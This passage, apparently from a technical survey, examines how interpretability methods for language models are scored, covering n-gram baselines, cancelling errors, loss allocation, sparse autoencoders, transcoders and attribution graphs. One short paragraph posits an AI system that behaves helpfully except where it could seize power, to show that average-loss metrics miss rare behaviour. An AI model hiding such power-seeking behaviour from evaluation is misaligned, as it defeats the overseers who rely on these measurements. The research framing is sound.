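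In the running example, an n-gram model with a loss of 3.5 would score 85 percent against zero ablation but about 0.01 percent on compute recovered. The second score fits Vaintrob's remark that n-gram models have a worse loss than even very small transformers.

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how closely such counts track a transformer's predictions, using a more flexible set of rules. Each rule uses up to seven recent tokens and either keeps a token, ignores it or treats it as a wildcard that any token can fill. In one example, the transformer had to predict the next word of a children's story after "Roxy loved to". The best-fitting rule matches a full stop, any one token, and then "loved to". The most common next word after this pattern in the training data is "play", which the transformer also predicted, although the story continues with "climb".

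For each prediction, Nguyen picked the one rule out of 378 whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. The chosen rule had the same top token as a 160-million-parameter model 78 percent of the time on 100 stories the model had not seen in training, or 79 percent with a different measure of closeness. For a larger model tested on Wikipedia, the top tokens matched 68 percent of the time.

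These figures are high for rules that don't look inside the network, but they depend heavily on how the rule is chosen. A single procedure fixed in advance, which always uses the longest run of up to seven recent tokens found in the training data, matched the model on the stories only 56.7 percent of the time. The other 21 points came from having many rules and choosing among them after seeing the model's answer. Nguyen acknowledges this and calls the rules "descriptions, not explanations". Without the transformer, nobody would know which rule to apply, so the rules cannot replace it. The 78 percent also can't be read as a share of performance explained, because it measures agreement on the top token rather than loss.

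AI safety researchers raised a good counter-argument to the n-gram objection in an online discussion. Nobody knows how to write a program by hand that predicts ordinary text nearly as well as a large language model, so anyone who recovered a very high fraction of the loss in terms a person could understand would have discovered a great deal, whatever the faults of the score. The argument is weaker for tasks such as sorting a list, where people already know algorithms that work perfectly. For these tasks, an explanation could recover all the loss while describing an algorithm the network doesn't use, so researchers have to check it against the network's internals.

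The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. The n-gram result shows that 85 percent is easy to get against a bad baseline, while the counter-argument is about losses much closer to the original model's than n-grams can get. The two sides still disagree about how close the loss needs to be. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* estimates that explaining less than 98 percent of GPT-4's performance, measured from a baseline of single-word or word-pair frequencies, would reduce it to the level of GPT-3.5, and that large models need a standard of roughly 99 percent. This is a rough estimate that the participant meant to double-check. Another participant doubts that any method will reach 99 percent, because they expect models to be large collections of dull heuristics that interact in messy ways. They also suspect that some of the lost performance comes from clumsy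 ablations rather than missing ideas.

Vaintrob has a different reason for not requiring an explanation to account for all of a model's performance. Some of what lowers the loss is memorised trivia, such as a quotation from obscure fan fiction that appears in a few dozen documents. A complete account of the loss would have to include the machinery for that quotation, which hardly anybody wants explained. So the last few percent probably contain both the most interesting abilities and a lot of trivia, and the score does not separate them.

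Vaintrob proposes "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and stating what that precision is. One could say, for example, that an explanation of a new model performs about as well as a named older model. One could also deliberately degrade the original network, by searching at random near its trained weights for a network with a loss of, say, 2.2, and repeat the experiment on that network. The hope is that memorised details, which take up a lot of the network and improve the loss very little, disappear first, so that a finding about general mechanisms should survive. The proposal has no results so far, and Vaintrob acknowledges that there are probably better measures of precision than loss. Reporting the raw losses beside any percentage would already solve much of the problem with no extra work.

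### Errors that cancel

All these scores use average loss, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 could mean that the replacement model's loss is 1.0 higher on half of the tokens and 0.6 lower on the other half. A lower loss than the original's doesn't make the replacement a better explanation, because it means the replacement doesn't reproduce the original's mistakes.

Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, constructed a case in which the errors cancel completely. The task is to add four numbers: three digits from 0 to 9 and a last number that is either 1 or −1. The model computes the sum and then adds 2, so its error is always 2. To test the false hypothesis that the model ignores the last number, one replaces that number with the last number from a randomly chosen input. Half the time the new number is the same as the old one, and the error is still 2. A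 quarter of the time a 1 becomes −1, which corrects the model's mistake, and the error is 0. The other quarter of the time a −1 becomes 1, and the error is 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score.

The example is artificial, and the cancellation requires a model that already makes errors, since a model with no errors cannot improve. But language models always have some loss, so cancellation is always possible. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the scores of individual examples instead of only the average. For instance, one could average the absolute change in each example's error. In the adding task this average is 1, which exposes the false hypothesis.

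For language models, a stricter score is the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and the replacement's. It is the expected rise in loss from using the replacement when the next token is drawn from the original model's probabilities instead of from the text. Any departure from the original therefore counts against the replacement, even one that happens to predict the text better. Finding where the two models disagree still requires looking at individual examples.

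*Causal scrubbing* nevertheless argues for the average loss, because matching a model's full output means explaining any noise in its behaviour. By that standard, even a network with random weights, which does nothing interesting, would need a detailed explanation. Someone asking why a model does well on average can reasonably leave out noise that does not affect the average. For a replacement model, I think the KL divergence is the better test, because the claim is that it behaves like the original.

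The same KL divergence probably also reflects far more internal damage in GPT-4 than in GPT-2, according to a comment in the thread started by Bushnaq. With 95 percent of its circuits destroyed, GPT-4 might still get many of the common predictions roughly right. A small divergence is therefore weaker evidence of a good explanation in a strong model than in a weak one.

No average of losses or divergences covers inputs missing from the test data. Suppose an AI system behaves helpfully except in the rare situations where it could seize power. On ordinary text, the explanation "it behaves like a helpful assistant" would recover all of the loss and have a KL divergence of zero, but it would be wrong about how the system behaves in those rare situations, which matter most.

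## Dividing the loss among weights and training examples

Loss recovered and compute recovered are scores for an explanation as a whole. Another approach is to divide the loss itself among the network's weights, its skills or the examples it learned from. This division can be exact, but the shares help explain the network only if a person can tell what each one is for.

### Crediting weights for each training step

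Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, and the loss changes a little at each one. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divided these changes among individual weights, a method they called loss change allocation. A weight's share of one step is roughly the gradient times the distance the weight moved:

share of weight i ≈ ∂L/∂wᵢ × change in wᵢ

A negative share means that the weight helped to lower the loss.

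Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its loss is (3 − a − b)². Both weights start at 0, where the loss is 9. One step moves a to 2 and b to −1, which lowers the loss to 4. The gradient at the start is −6 for each weight. The formula multiplies this by each weight's change, assigning −12 to a and +6 to b. These shares add up to −6, but the loss changed by −5. The two differ because the gradient shrank from −6 to −4 during the step. Using the average gradient, −5, gives shares of −10 and +5, which add up to the actual change.

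The general method is to integrate the gradient along the path the weights follow, much as integrated gradients does for inputs. Each weight then gets a share of the change in loss, and the shares add up exactly to the total. Lan and colleagues approximated the integral by measuring the gradient at several points within each step, which kept the cumulative error below 1 percent.

The path affects the shares but not the total. If a had moved first, it would have lowered the loss from 9 to 1, and b would then have raised it to 4, giving shares of −8 and +3. Lan and colleagues used the path that training actually took, which makes sense for a history of training.

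The researchers applied the method to small image classifiers. On average, only 50 to 58 percent of the weights that had any effect lowered the loss in a given step, and most weights kept switching between lowering and raising it. In one network, the first and last layers raised the loss over training as a whole, and this pattern was consistent across ten runs. When the researchers froze the last layer at its random starting values, the network reached a lower loss, which is good evidence that the shares reflected a real problem. Freezing the first layer did not help, because the other layers then lowered the loss less.

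They suspected that the last layer's updates came too late. Their training method used momentum, so each update combined current and earlier gradients, which were nine steps old on average. As they shortened this delay for the last layer alone, its share went steadily from raising the loss to lowering it, while the neighbouring layers' shares got worse. A layer's share therefore depends on how the other layers are training. It also doesn't measure how much the finished network needs that layer, since training the last layer raised the loss on balance, yet the network could not classify anything without it.

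### Treating the loss as a sum over skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a division that would be easier to interpret. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of indivisible skills, called quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not. For example, say four skills cover 50, 25, 15 and 10 percent of tokens, and the loss on a token is 1 if the model has the skill and 3 if it does not. A model with the first two skills has an average loss of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. Learning the third would lower this by 0.15 × 2 = 0.3. A skill's share is therefore its frequency times the amount it lowers the loss on each token it covers.

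The model was meant to explain why average loss falls smoothly as language models grow, even though some abilities appear suddenly. If the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), and models learn common skills first, then the loss that can still be removed after n skills are learned is roughly proportional to n^−α. Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset of 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed this pattern. Networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, roughly from the most common to the rarest, while the overall loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, at least on data built from separate skills.

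"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" looked for skills in ordinary text using 10,000 tokens that a small language model predicted almost perfectly. It calculated the gradient of the loss on each token with respect to the model's weights, then grouped tokens with similar gradients, since predictions that rely on the same mechanism should respond similarly to changes in the weights. Many, but not all, of the 400 groups were coherent. One contained continuations of number sequences, while in most others the predicted token was always the same, usually for a consistent reason.

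The sizes of the groups gave a rough test of the theory. On a logarithmic plot of size against rank, the slope was −1.24, while the scaling law for these models implied −1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they counted this as agreement. The test is weak because slopes within 0.2 of the measured one, from −1.04 to −1.44, correspond to values of α from 0.04 to 0.44, which are very different scaling laws. The grouping also left out the tokens that the model predicts badly. Tokens with almost no loss are common, but the badly predicted ones account for most of the average loss.

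The grouping also assigns every token to exactly one skill. But when Michaud and colleagues compared models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute to predicting each of those tokens. They call such tokens polygenic, after traits that depend on many genes, and concede that it might be simpler to describe learning as a smooth process. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the quanta found this way often do not correspond to interpretable skills, and that the theory leaves out how skills build on one another.

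Much larger experiments have since supported the idea that learning happens in steps. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) carried out more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and took its midpoint as the time the model learned that token. The distribution of these times, combined with one average curve shape, closely reproduced the rate at which the overall loss fell. Adjusting the training data according to learning times also made the loss fall 11 percent faster. But an S-shaped curve has only one step, so each token gets a single learning time even if several skills contributed to predicting it. The method also doesn't link learning times to parts of the network.

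In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) extended loss change allocation to handle polygenic tokens. They divided each token's change in loss among directions in weight space, which are combinations of weights that move together, and grouped the tokens separately for each direction, so a token can belong to several groups. In a small model that adds three-digit numbers, they looked for a group of answer digits that require carrying a one. Carries made up 51 percent of the best group they found using plain loss curves, 79 percent when they credited individual weights, and 97 percent when they credited directions. These figures describe only the best group for each method, and the models had just three layers.

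In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) let skills depend on each other. In their theory, a model learns a skill earlier if many examples need it and if skills the model already has make it easier. For example, computing x⁸ is much easier for a model that can already square a number. They recovered candidate skills from a small transformer that turns numerals into English number names, and used them to build a model that preserved much of the transformer's behaviour. When skills depend on each other, the loss is no longer a simple sum. If a prediction needs two skills together, there is no unique way to divide the improvement between them, just as there is no unique way to divide a product between its two components.

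### Dividing up a prediction's sensitivity

NPEFF, a method from Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, also allows several factors per prediction. It divides up how sensitive a prediction is to the weights, instead of its loss. The starting point is each example's Fisher information matrix F, a table with one row and one column per weight. If one changes the weights by a small amount δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

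KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

NPEFF approximates the matrix for every example as a sum of the same rank-one matrices in different amounts:

F ≈ c₁h₁h₁ᵀ + c₂h₂h₂ᵀ + …

The vectors h are the same for all examples, while the coefficients c vary between examples and can't be negative. The KL divergence becomes ½[c₁(h₁·δ)² + c₂(h₂·δ)² + …], so no component can cancel another. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are perpendicular and equally long, and an example has coefficients of 3 and 1. Moving the weights along h₁ then produces three times the KL divergence of moving them equally far along h₂.

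Matena and Raffel tested the method on a language model with 360 million parameters. They showed people the examples with the highest coefficients for a component and asked whether these had a common theme, such as questions about losing weight quickly. People found a theme for 78 percent of components on one task and 90 percent on another, but for at most 3 percent of randomly chosen groups. To check that the components affected the model's predictions, Matena and Raffel moved the weights along a component's direction. Across four tasks, this changed predictions on the component's top examples 12 to 45 times as much as on random examples. The ratios were 4 to 33 for directions found by grouping gradients.

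In *NPEFF*, an earlier version of the work, Matena and Raffel tested the method on a transformer compiled from a hand-written program, so they knew which concepts it used. In 30 of 32 components, the top examples all shared one of those concepts. With 128 components, this was true of 92. They also tried to repair a trained model by disrupting 48 components that seemed to correspond to faulty rules. Only four of these changes raised accuracy by half a percentage point or more.

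These are good checks that the components are real, but they don't measure how much of the model the components cover. The approximation error gives some idea of that. Even with 2,048 components, the approximation left 36 percent of the squared size of the Fisher matrices for new examples unexplained on one task and 39 percent on another. Matena and Raffel also caution that the components don't show which algorithm the model runs. A component shows that some examples depend on the same direction in weight space, but researchers still have to work out what the weights along that direction compute.

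Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, instead grouped predictions by how parts of a network respond when a particular token becomes slightly more common in the data. In a model with 14 million parameters, they found 510 interpretable groups, half of which matched features from sparse autoencoders.

### Writing out every connection

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) lists the connections through which a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters makes its predictions. None of the methods above provides such a list.

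The original weights are hard to read because they connect numbers in the residual stream that have no individual meaning. Turner and colleagues instead calculated virtual weights, which give the direct effect of one readable unit on another. For example, the token "IN" adds its embedding to the stream, and the model scores "E" by taking the dot product of the stream with a vector for "E". The virtual weight from "IN" to "E" is the dot product of the "IN" embedding and the "E" vector. To get readable units inside the MLP as well, they trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to imitate it.

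The virtual weights fall into six families. The inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, and each of the model's four attention heads has its own set of connections.

| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input directly to output token | 21.0 million |
| Feature to output token | 16.8 million |
| Input directly to feature | 21.0 million |
| Input through a head to output token | 83.9 million |
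| Input through a head to feature | 83.9 million |
| Pair of inputs to a head's attention | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million parameters, over a hundred times the original number. The expanded model reproduces the original's outputs exactly if one adds back the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder misses.

All these connections share a residual stream of only 256 numbers, so the model cannot set them independently. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) illustrates the consequences with a small network that stores five features as a pentagon. The virtual weight from each feature to itself is 1, which the network needs, but neighbouring features overlap, and this gives them an unwanted virtual weight of about 0.31. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

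### Effective and helpful weights

Turner and colleagues scored the virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the model's predictions, estimated as the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight. For a virtual weight w that leads directly to output token j, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

Here s is the activation of the source and pⱼ is the probability that the model gives token j. Suppose w is 2 and the source is a token that makes up 1 percent of the text, with s = 1 when it is present and 0 otherwise. If the model then gives token j a probability of 0.1, the effectiveness is ½ × 4 × 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0018. If other connections lower that probability to 0.0001, the effectiveness is about 900 times smaller, although the weight is the same.

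Helpfulness is the average rise in loss from removing the weight. In the same example, with a probability of 0.1, removing the weight raises the loss by 1.91 when token j is the right answer and lowers it by 0.09 when j is wrong. The weight is therefore helpful if j is right more than about 4.5 percent of the time that the source is present.

The largest direct weight from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN", because other connections almost always outweigh it. Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moves it far down the list and moves up sensible upper-case continuations, such as "T" and the "E" that completes "ACETYLCHOLINE".

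Turner and colleagues calculated effectiveness for every virtual weight, but helpfulness takes so much computation that they estimated it for a random sample of 7,765, using a billion tokens of text. On average, 47.6 percent of the sampled weights were helpful and 12.7 percent had no effect, so about 40 percent were harmful. Many of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The harmful effects totaled only 8 percent as much as the helpful ones. Just 2.43 percent of the weights accounted for 90 percent of the total helpfulness, and 13.6 percent accounted for 99 percent.

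Helpfulness is measured in the same units as the loss, but it does not divide the loss exactly. The trained model has a loss of 3.38, which is 4.94 lower than the loss of 8.32 from giving every token the same probability. Scaling up the sample's helpful and harmful effects to all 331 million weights gives a net total of about 5.7. Sampling error may explain part of the difference, since fewer than 200 weights make up most of the sample's total. But even without sampling error, effects measured by removing one weight at a time need not add up to the total improvement, for the same reason that leave-one-out scores failed for max(a, b).

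### Removing the weights

A direct test is to remove many weights at once. Turner and colleagues removed them in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage. Most virtual weights can be removed with little harm to performance, but the 50 million that remain are still 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Cutting the expanded model down to roughly the original number badly hurt its performance.

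This experiment did not remove exactly the unhelpful weights, because nobody has calculated which of the 331 million weights are unhelpful. Effectiveness is a good substitute at the top of the ranking, where nearly all the weights are helpful, but the middle contains both helpful and harmful weights. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would make the model much sparser, since so many weights help a little. The estimate that 2.43 percent of weights provide 90 percent of the helpfulness is more encouraging, but that is still about 8 million weights, and they have not shown that a model with only those weights would work.

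The remaining weights can also be hard to interpret. One feature is active on line breaks in certain blocks of computer code. Attention provides the signal that switches it on, and strong negative weights from other kinds of white space block that signal everywhere except at line breaks. The feature's largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but other position weights that arrive through attention almost cancel them, so the direct weights alone would wrongly suggest that the feature detects where a token is. Effectiveness did put the negative white-space weights near the top of the list, but the researchers could not understand the feature from a single column of weights and had to compare several paths.

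It is also not always safe to ignore interference weights. Both scores are averages over text like the training data, so they rate a connection low if it matters only on unusual inputs. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. Removing these weights could therefore give a clearer account of what the model learned but a less accurate one of what it would do under attack. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably mostly ignore these weights, but say that this needs serious scrutiny.

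A one-layer model is also an unusually easy case. Its inputs and outputs are tokens, which people can already read, and this model leaves out the normalization steps that would prevent the matrices from multiplying out exactly. In a deep network, many virtual weights would connect features in different layers, and their effects would pass through further layers before reaching the output. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features, so ten million features would have 100 trillion possible connections. Turner and colleagues do not expect their scores to scale to the largest models. They suspect it would be better to find different units, perhaps ones that treat whole languages or parts of speech together, so that far fewer connections are needed.

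## Replacing activations with learned features

Turner and colleagues could list every connection because their transformer had only one layer. For larger models, researchers more often replace the activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to reproduce a vector of activations, such as the residual stream at one position, from a few features. In the TopK version, which Gao and colleagues used on GPT-4, the equations are

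z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder subtracts a learned vector b from the activations x and multiplies the result by the matrix W_enc, which gives every feature in the dictionary a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. The matrix W_dec contains one vector per feature. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active features' vectors, each multiplied by its score, plus b.

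Suppose x is (1, 2), b is zero, and the dictionary has three features with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder scores each feature by its dot product with x, the scores are 1, 2 and 2.2. With k = 1, only the third feature stays on, and the reconstruction is 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76). The squared error is 0.32² + 0.24² = 0.16.

Training adjusts the two matrices and b to reduce the average squared error, using 40 billion tokens in the case of GPT-4. Nobody specifies what the features should mean, so researchers try to work that out afterwards by looking at the texts on which each feature is active. Some of the GPT-4 features were active on the same concept in several languages, but Gao and colleagues acknowledged that many randomly sampled activations did not yet fit a single clear meaning.

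Earlier autoencoders kept most features off by penalizing activation in the loss. The penalty also shrinks the remaining activations, which distorts the reconstruction. TopK does not need the penalty, but a feature that never reaches the top k gets no training signal and stays dead. In some of Gao and colleagues' experiments, up to 90 percent of features died. They cut this to 7 percent in their largest autoencoder by giving each feature the same direction in the encoder and the decoder at the start of training, and by adding a second loss that trains dead features to reproduce what the active ones miss.

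They then replaced GPT-4's stream at every position with the largest autoencoder's reconstruction of it, which gave the scores of 98.2 and 10 percent described earlier.

### Diminishing returns from larger dictionaries

Gao and colleagues measured how the reconstruction error depends on the number of features in the dictionary, n, and the number active at once, k. They divided the squared error by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess. With 32 active features, the formula they fitted for GPT-4 is approximately

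error ≈ 0.20 + 1.49 · n^(−0.163)

The formula gives an error of 0.42 for a dictionary of 131,072 features and 0.36 for one of about a million. Doubling the dictionary shrinks the second term by 11 percent, but the first term stays at 0.20 no matter how large n gets. Allowing 128 active features instead of 32 only lowers the first term to about 0.18.

The researchers had not been sure there would be a floor, but including one made the formula fit much better. The floor may exist because the activations contain some unstructured noise, which a dictionary can hardly compress. It may also exist because they contain structure that sums of a few features cannot capture, in which case any dictionary of a practical size would miss part of what the model represents. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

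### Imitating a computation

An autoencoder describes what the model's activations contain at one point, but not how the model computed them. Tracing how one autoencoder feature leads to another means going through an MLP, where a feature typically involves a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this with transcoders, which read an MLP's input and predict its output. A transcoder also has an encoder and a decoder, but it can take the place of the whole MLP:

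a = σ(W_enc x)

ŷ = W_dec a

Here x is the MLP's input, ŷ is the prediction of its output, and σ is a function that sets most features to zero.

Researchers can train one transcoder for each layer, but the resulting explanations are often long, because models tend to repeat or strengthen the same information in layer after layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ is then a sum over the features of all layers up to ℓ:

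ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a¹ + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a² + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) compared per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which a model should continue with "Denmark". The per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with Copenhagen features in the first layer. The result is easier to read, but its steps no longer correspond one to one with those in the original model.

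Both designs are trained to minimize reconstruction error, so a good transcoder closely matches each MLP's output. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. Doubling the dictionary size lowered the error by about 11 percent, and doubling the number of active features lowered it by about 9 percent. Their dictionary sizes varied only fourfold, which is too narrow a range to show whether the error would level off.

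Their best transcoder used 360 features per token, an average of ten per layer, and still missed 27 percent of the variation in the MLPs' outputs. The error was largest in the middle layers. With exactly ten features in every layer, it exceeded 40 percent in layers 15 to 19, and letting the transcoder move features there from easier layers reduced it by less than two percentage points. Ameisen and colleagues found the more abstract features in the middle layers, so the average error may understate how much of the interesting computation is missing.

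### Replacing every MLP at once

Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, built a replacement model by replacing every MLP's output with the cross-layer transcoder's output. The attention layers kept their original weights and ran as usual. This is a much harder test than splicing in one autoencoder, because a slight error in the first reconstruction gives the next layer's features an input unlike any in their training data. The errors can then build up from layer to layer.

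The test used an 18-layer research model and a transcoder with 10 million features. On the original model's own activations, the transcoder missed about 11.5 percent of the variation with an average of 88 features active per token. When it replaced all the MLPs, the most probable next token matched the original model's on only 50 percent of the test prompts.

This figure comes only from prompts that the original model completed correctly and with less than 80 percent confidence, which the researchers chose to exclude easy tokens. Since the original was right on all of them, the replacement model was wrong on half. The two models would probably agree more often on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, still gives about 50 percent as the match rate for complete replacement.

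The damage to predictions depends on more than the size of the reconstruction error. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and set the rest to zero. This worked badly on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, until they trained a linear map to correct each MLP's output. The sparsified model's predictions then had a lower KL divergence from the original model's than those of replacement models built from transcoders, even though its reconstruction was still much worse. They found the same pattern in other models. Adding more corrections improved the reconstruction but not the predictions.

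They conclude that some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. The comparison was not quite equal, because they trained the linear maps partly to reduce the KL divergence, while the transcoders had no such training. Some of the neurons' advantage may come from this extra training. It also explains why the result differs from that of Ameisen and colleagues, who found that transcoders did much better than neurons but gave the neurons no trained correction.

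### Error terms and frozen attention

The replacement model gets half of its predictions wrong, so it is unreliable for studying any particular prediction. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model with two corrections. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction on that prompt. They also fix each head's attention weights, and the scaling factors that normalize the activations, at the values recorded on that prompt.

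The local model's output then matches the original's exactly, however bad the transcoder is, because the error terms supply whatever the features miss. A very bad transcoder would have very large error terms. The corrections make the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so one can add up the contributions to each feature and draw them as an attribution graph.

In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activating features that promote the right letters in the right positions, which then promote "DAG". Error terms appear in such a graph as nodes without inputs. They influence later features, but nobody can trace what caused them or say what they mean.

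Error terms sometimes hide nearly all of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, for password-stealing software in a request with scrambled capitals and spelling. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request as harmful. Unusual prompts like this are probably hard for a transcoder trained mostly on normal text, but people studying a model's safety often care about them.

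Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error terms. The completeness score is the average share of each node's incoming influence that comes from features or words of the prompt instead of error terms, with more weight on important nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the final answer that traces back to the prompt without passing through an error term. Zhuo and colleagues reported an average completeness of 0.90 but a replacement score of only 0.62 for their best transcoder on 100 prompts.

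One would expect this gap when influence passes through a chain of steps. If 10 percent of the influence at each step came from error terms, only 0.9⁴, or 66 percent, would trace back to the prompt after four steps. The replacement score also does not measure how well the replacement model predicts, since both scores come from graphs that already include the corrections. The replacement score can rise when the reconstruction gets worse. Among the other transcoders in the study, one with an error of 32 percent and 452 active features scored 0.589, while one with an error of 28 percent and 360 active features scored 0.577. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the higher score to the larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths.

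Freezing attention leaves out a different part of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The model attends to the first "Sally" because it came after an earlier "Aunt", but the attribution graph takes the attention pattern as given, so it shows only that information moved from that "Sally" to the prediction. Similarly, when the model answered a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the option labelled B but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

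Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are essentially useless. Neither score captures this gap, because information carried by frozen attention counts as explained. A graph could have a replacement score of 1 and still omit why the model attended to the right word.

### Feature splitting

One response to large error terms is to train a larger dictionary, but broad features tend to split into narrower ones as a dictionary grows. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them. They found only features that were active on some of the prompts, and those from larger dictionaries tended to be less general.

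Each feature may have a sensible meaning, such as a particular kind of sentence in which "during" comes next, but someone who wants to know how the model chooses "during" has to find the related features and put them back together. Ameisen and colleagues do this by hand, grouping features that have a similar role on a prompt. A narrow feature can also activate in place of a broader one on some inputs, which leaves the broader feature with odd exceptions. Their example is a feature for American cities other than New York and Los Angeles.

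Splitting a feature improves the reconstruction even if it reveals nothing new about the model. Suppose the activations before "during" are (1, 0.2) in half of the texts and (1, −0.2) in the rest, and later layers ignore the second number. A single feature with the vector (1, 0) has a squared error of 0.04 on every text. Two features, one for each kind of text, reduce the error to zero, with still only one active at a time. However, the single feature is a simpler description of everything that matters to the prediction.

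Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could contain a feature for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature, but it would have no structure. They therefore do not consider it fair to compare the errors of dictionaries of different sizes. The example also implies that the floor in their formula describes the dictionaries people can train, rather than a strict mathematical limit.

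Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B to check whether larger dictionaries capture more of the model's structure. The transcoders in each pair differed only in their random starting values. If a feature reflects something in the model, both should learn it.

| Features in the dictionary | Features found in both runs | Their share of all activations |
|---|---|---|
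| 32,000 | 9,800 | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 13.7% |

Enlarging the dictionary from 256,000 to a million features added only 1,600 that appeared in both runs. The total of 22,000 is close to the 20,480 one gets by counting the positive and negative activations of the layer's 10,240 neurons separately. About half of the stable features closely matched a single neuron.

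The other features may still be meaningful. Many of them had hardly moved from their random starting values, so better training might make more of them stable. Transcoders also found some concepts that neurons did not represent cleanly, such as particular two-word phrases. Even so, most features in the largest dictionary depended on the random start, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a dictionary with lower error lists the model's own concepts more completely.

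### Matching outputs by a different method

An autoencoder's features can be a clumsy description of a model's state, but they describe activations that the model has. A transcoder involves a stronger claim because it replaces one function with another, which may work differently and so give different outputs from the original on new inputs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues that researchers, including Olah, underestimated how big a change it was to move from autoencoders to transcoders.

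Olah's example is a small network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned the same method. Olah then made one input, with a 1 in each of the first three places and 0 elsewhere, account for 5 percent of the data. On this data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that recognised this input and produced the whole output at once. The original network has no such feature. Training favoured it because it rewards having few active features, and this one could replace three.

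The difference matters once the input changes slightly. Suppose the invented feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes its value to the first three outputs. On the input (1, 1, 1), it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If the first input drops to 0.5, the network gives (0.5, 1, 1), but the feature on its own gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). In this example, training the transcoder to match the original network's response to small input changes removed the invented feature. Olah describes the note as very preliminary, and the network was far simpler than a language model.

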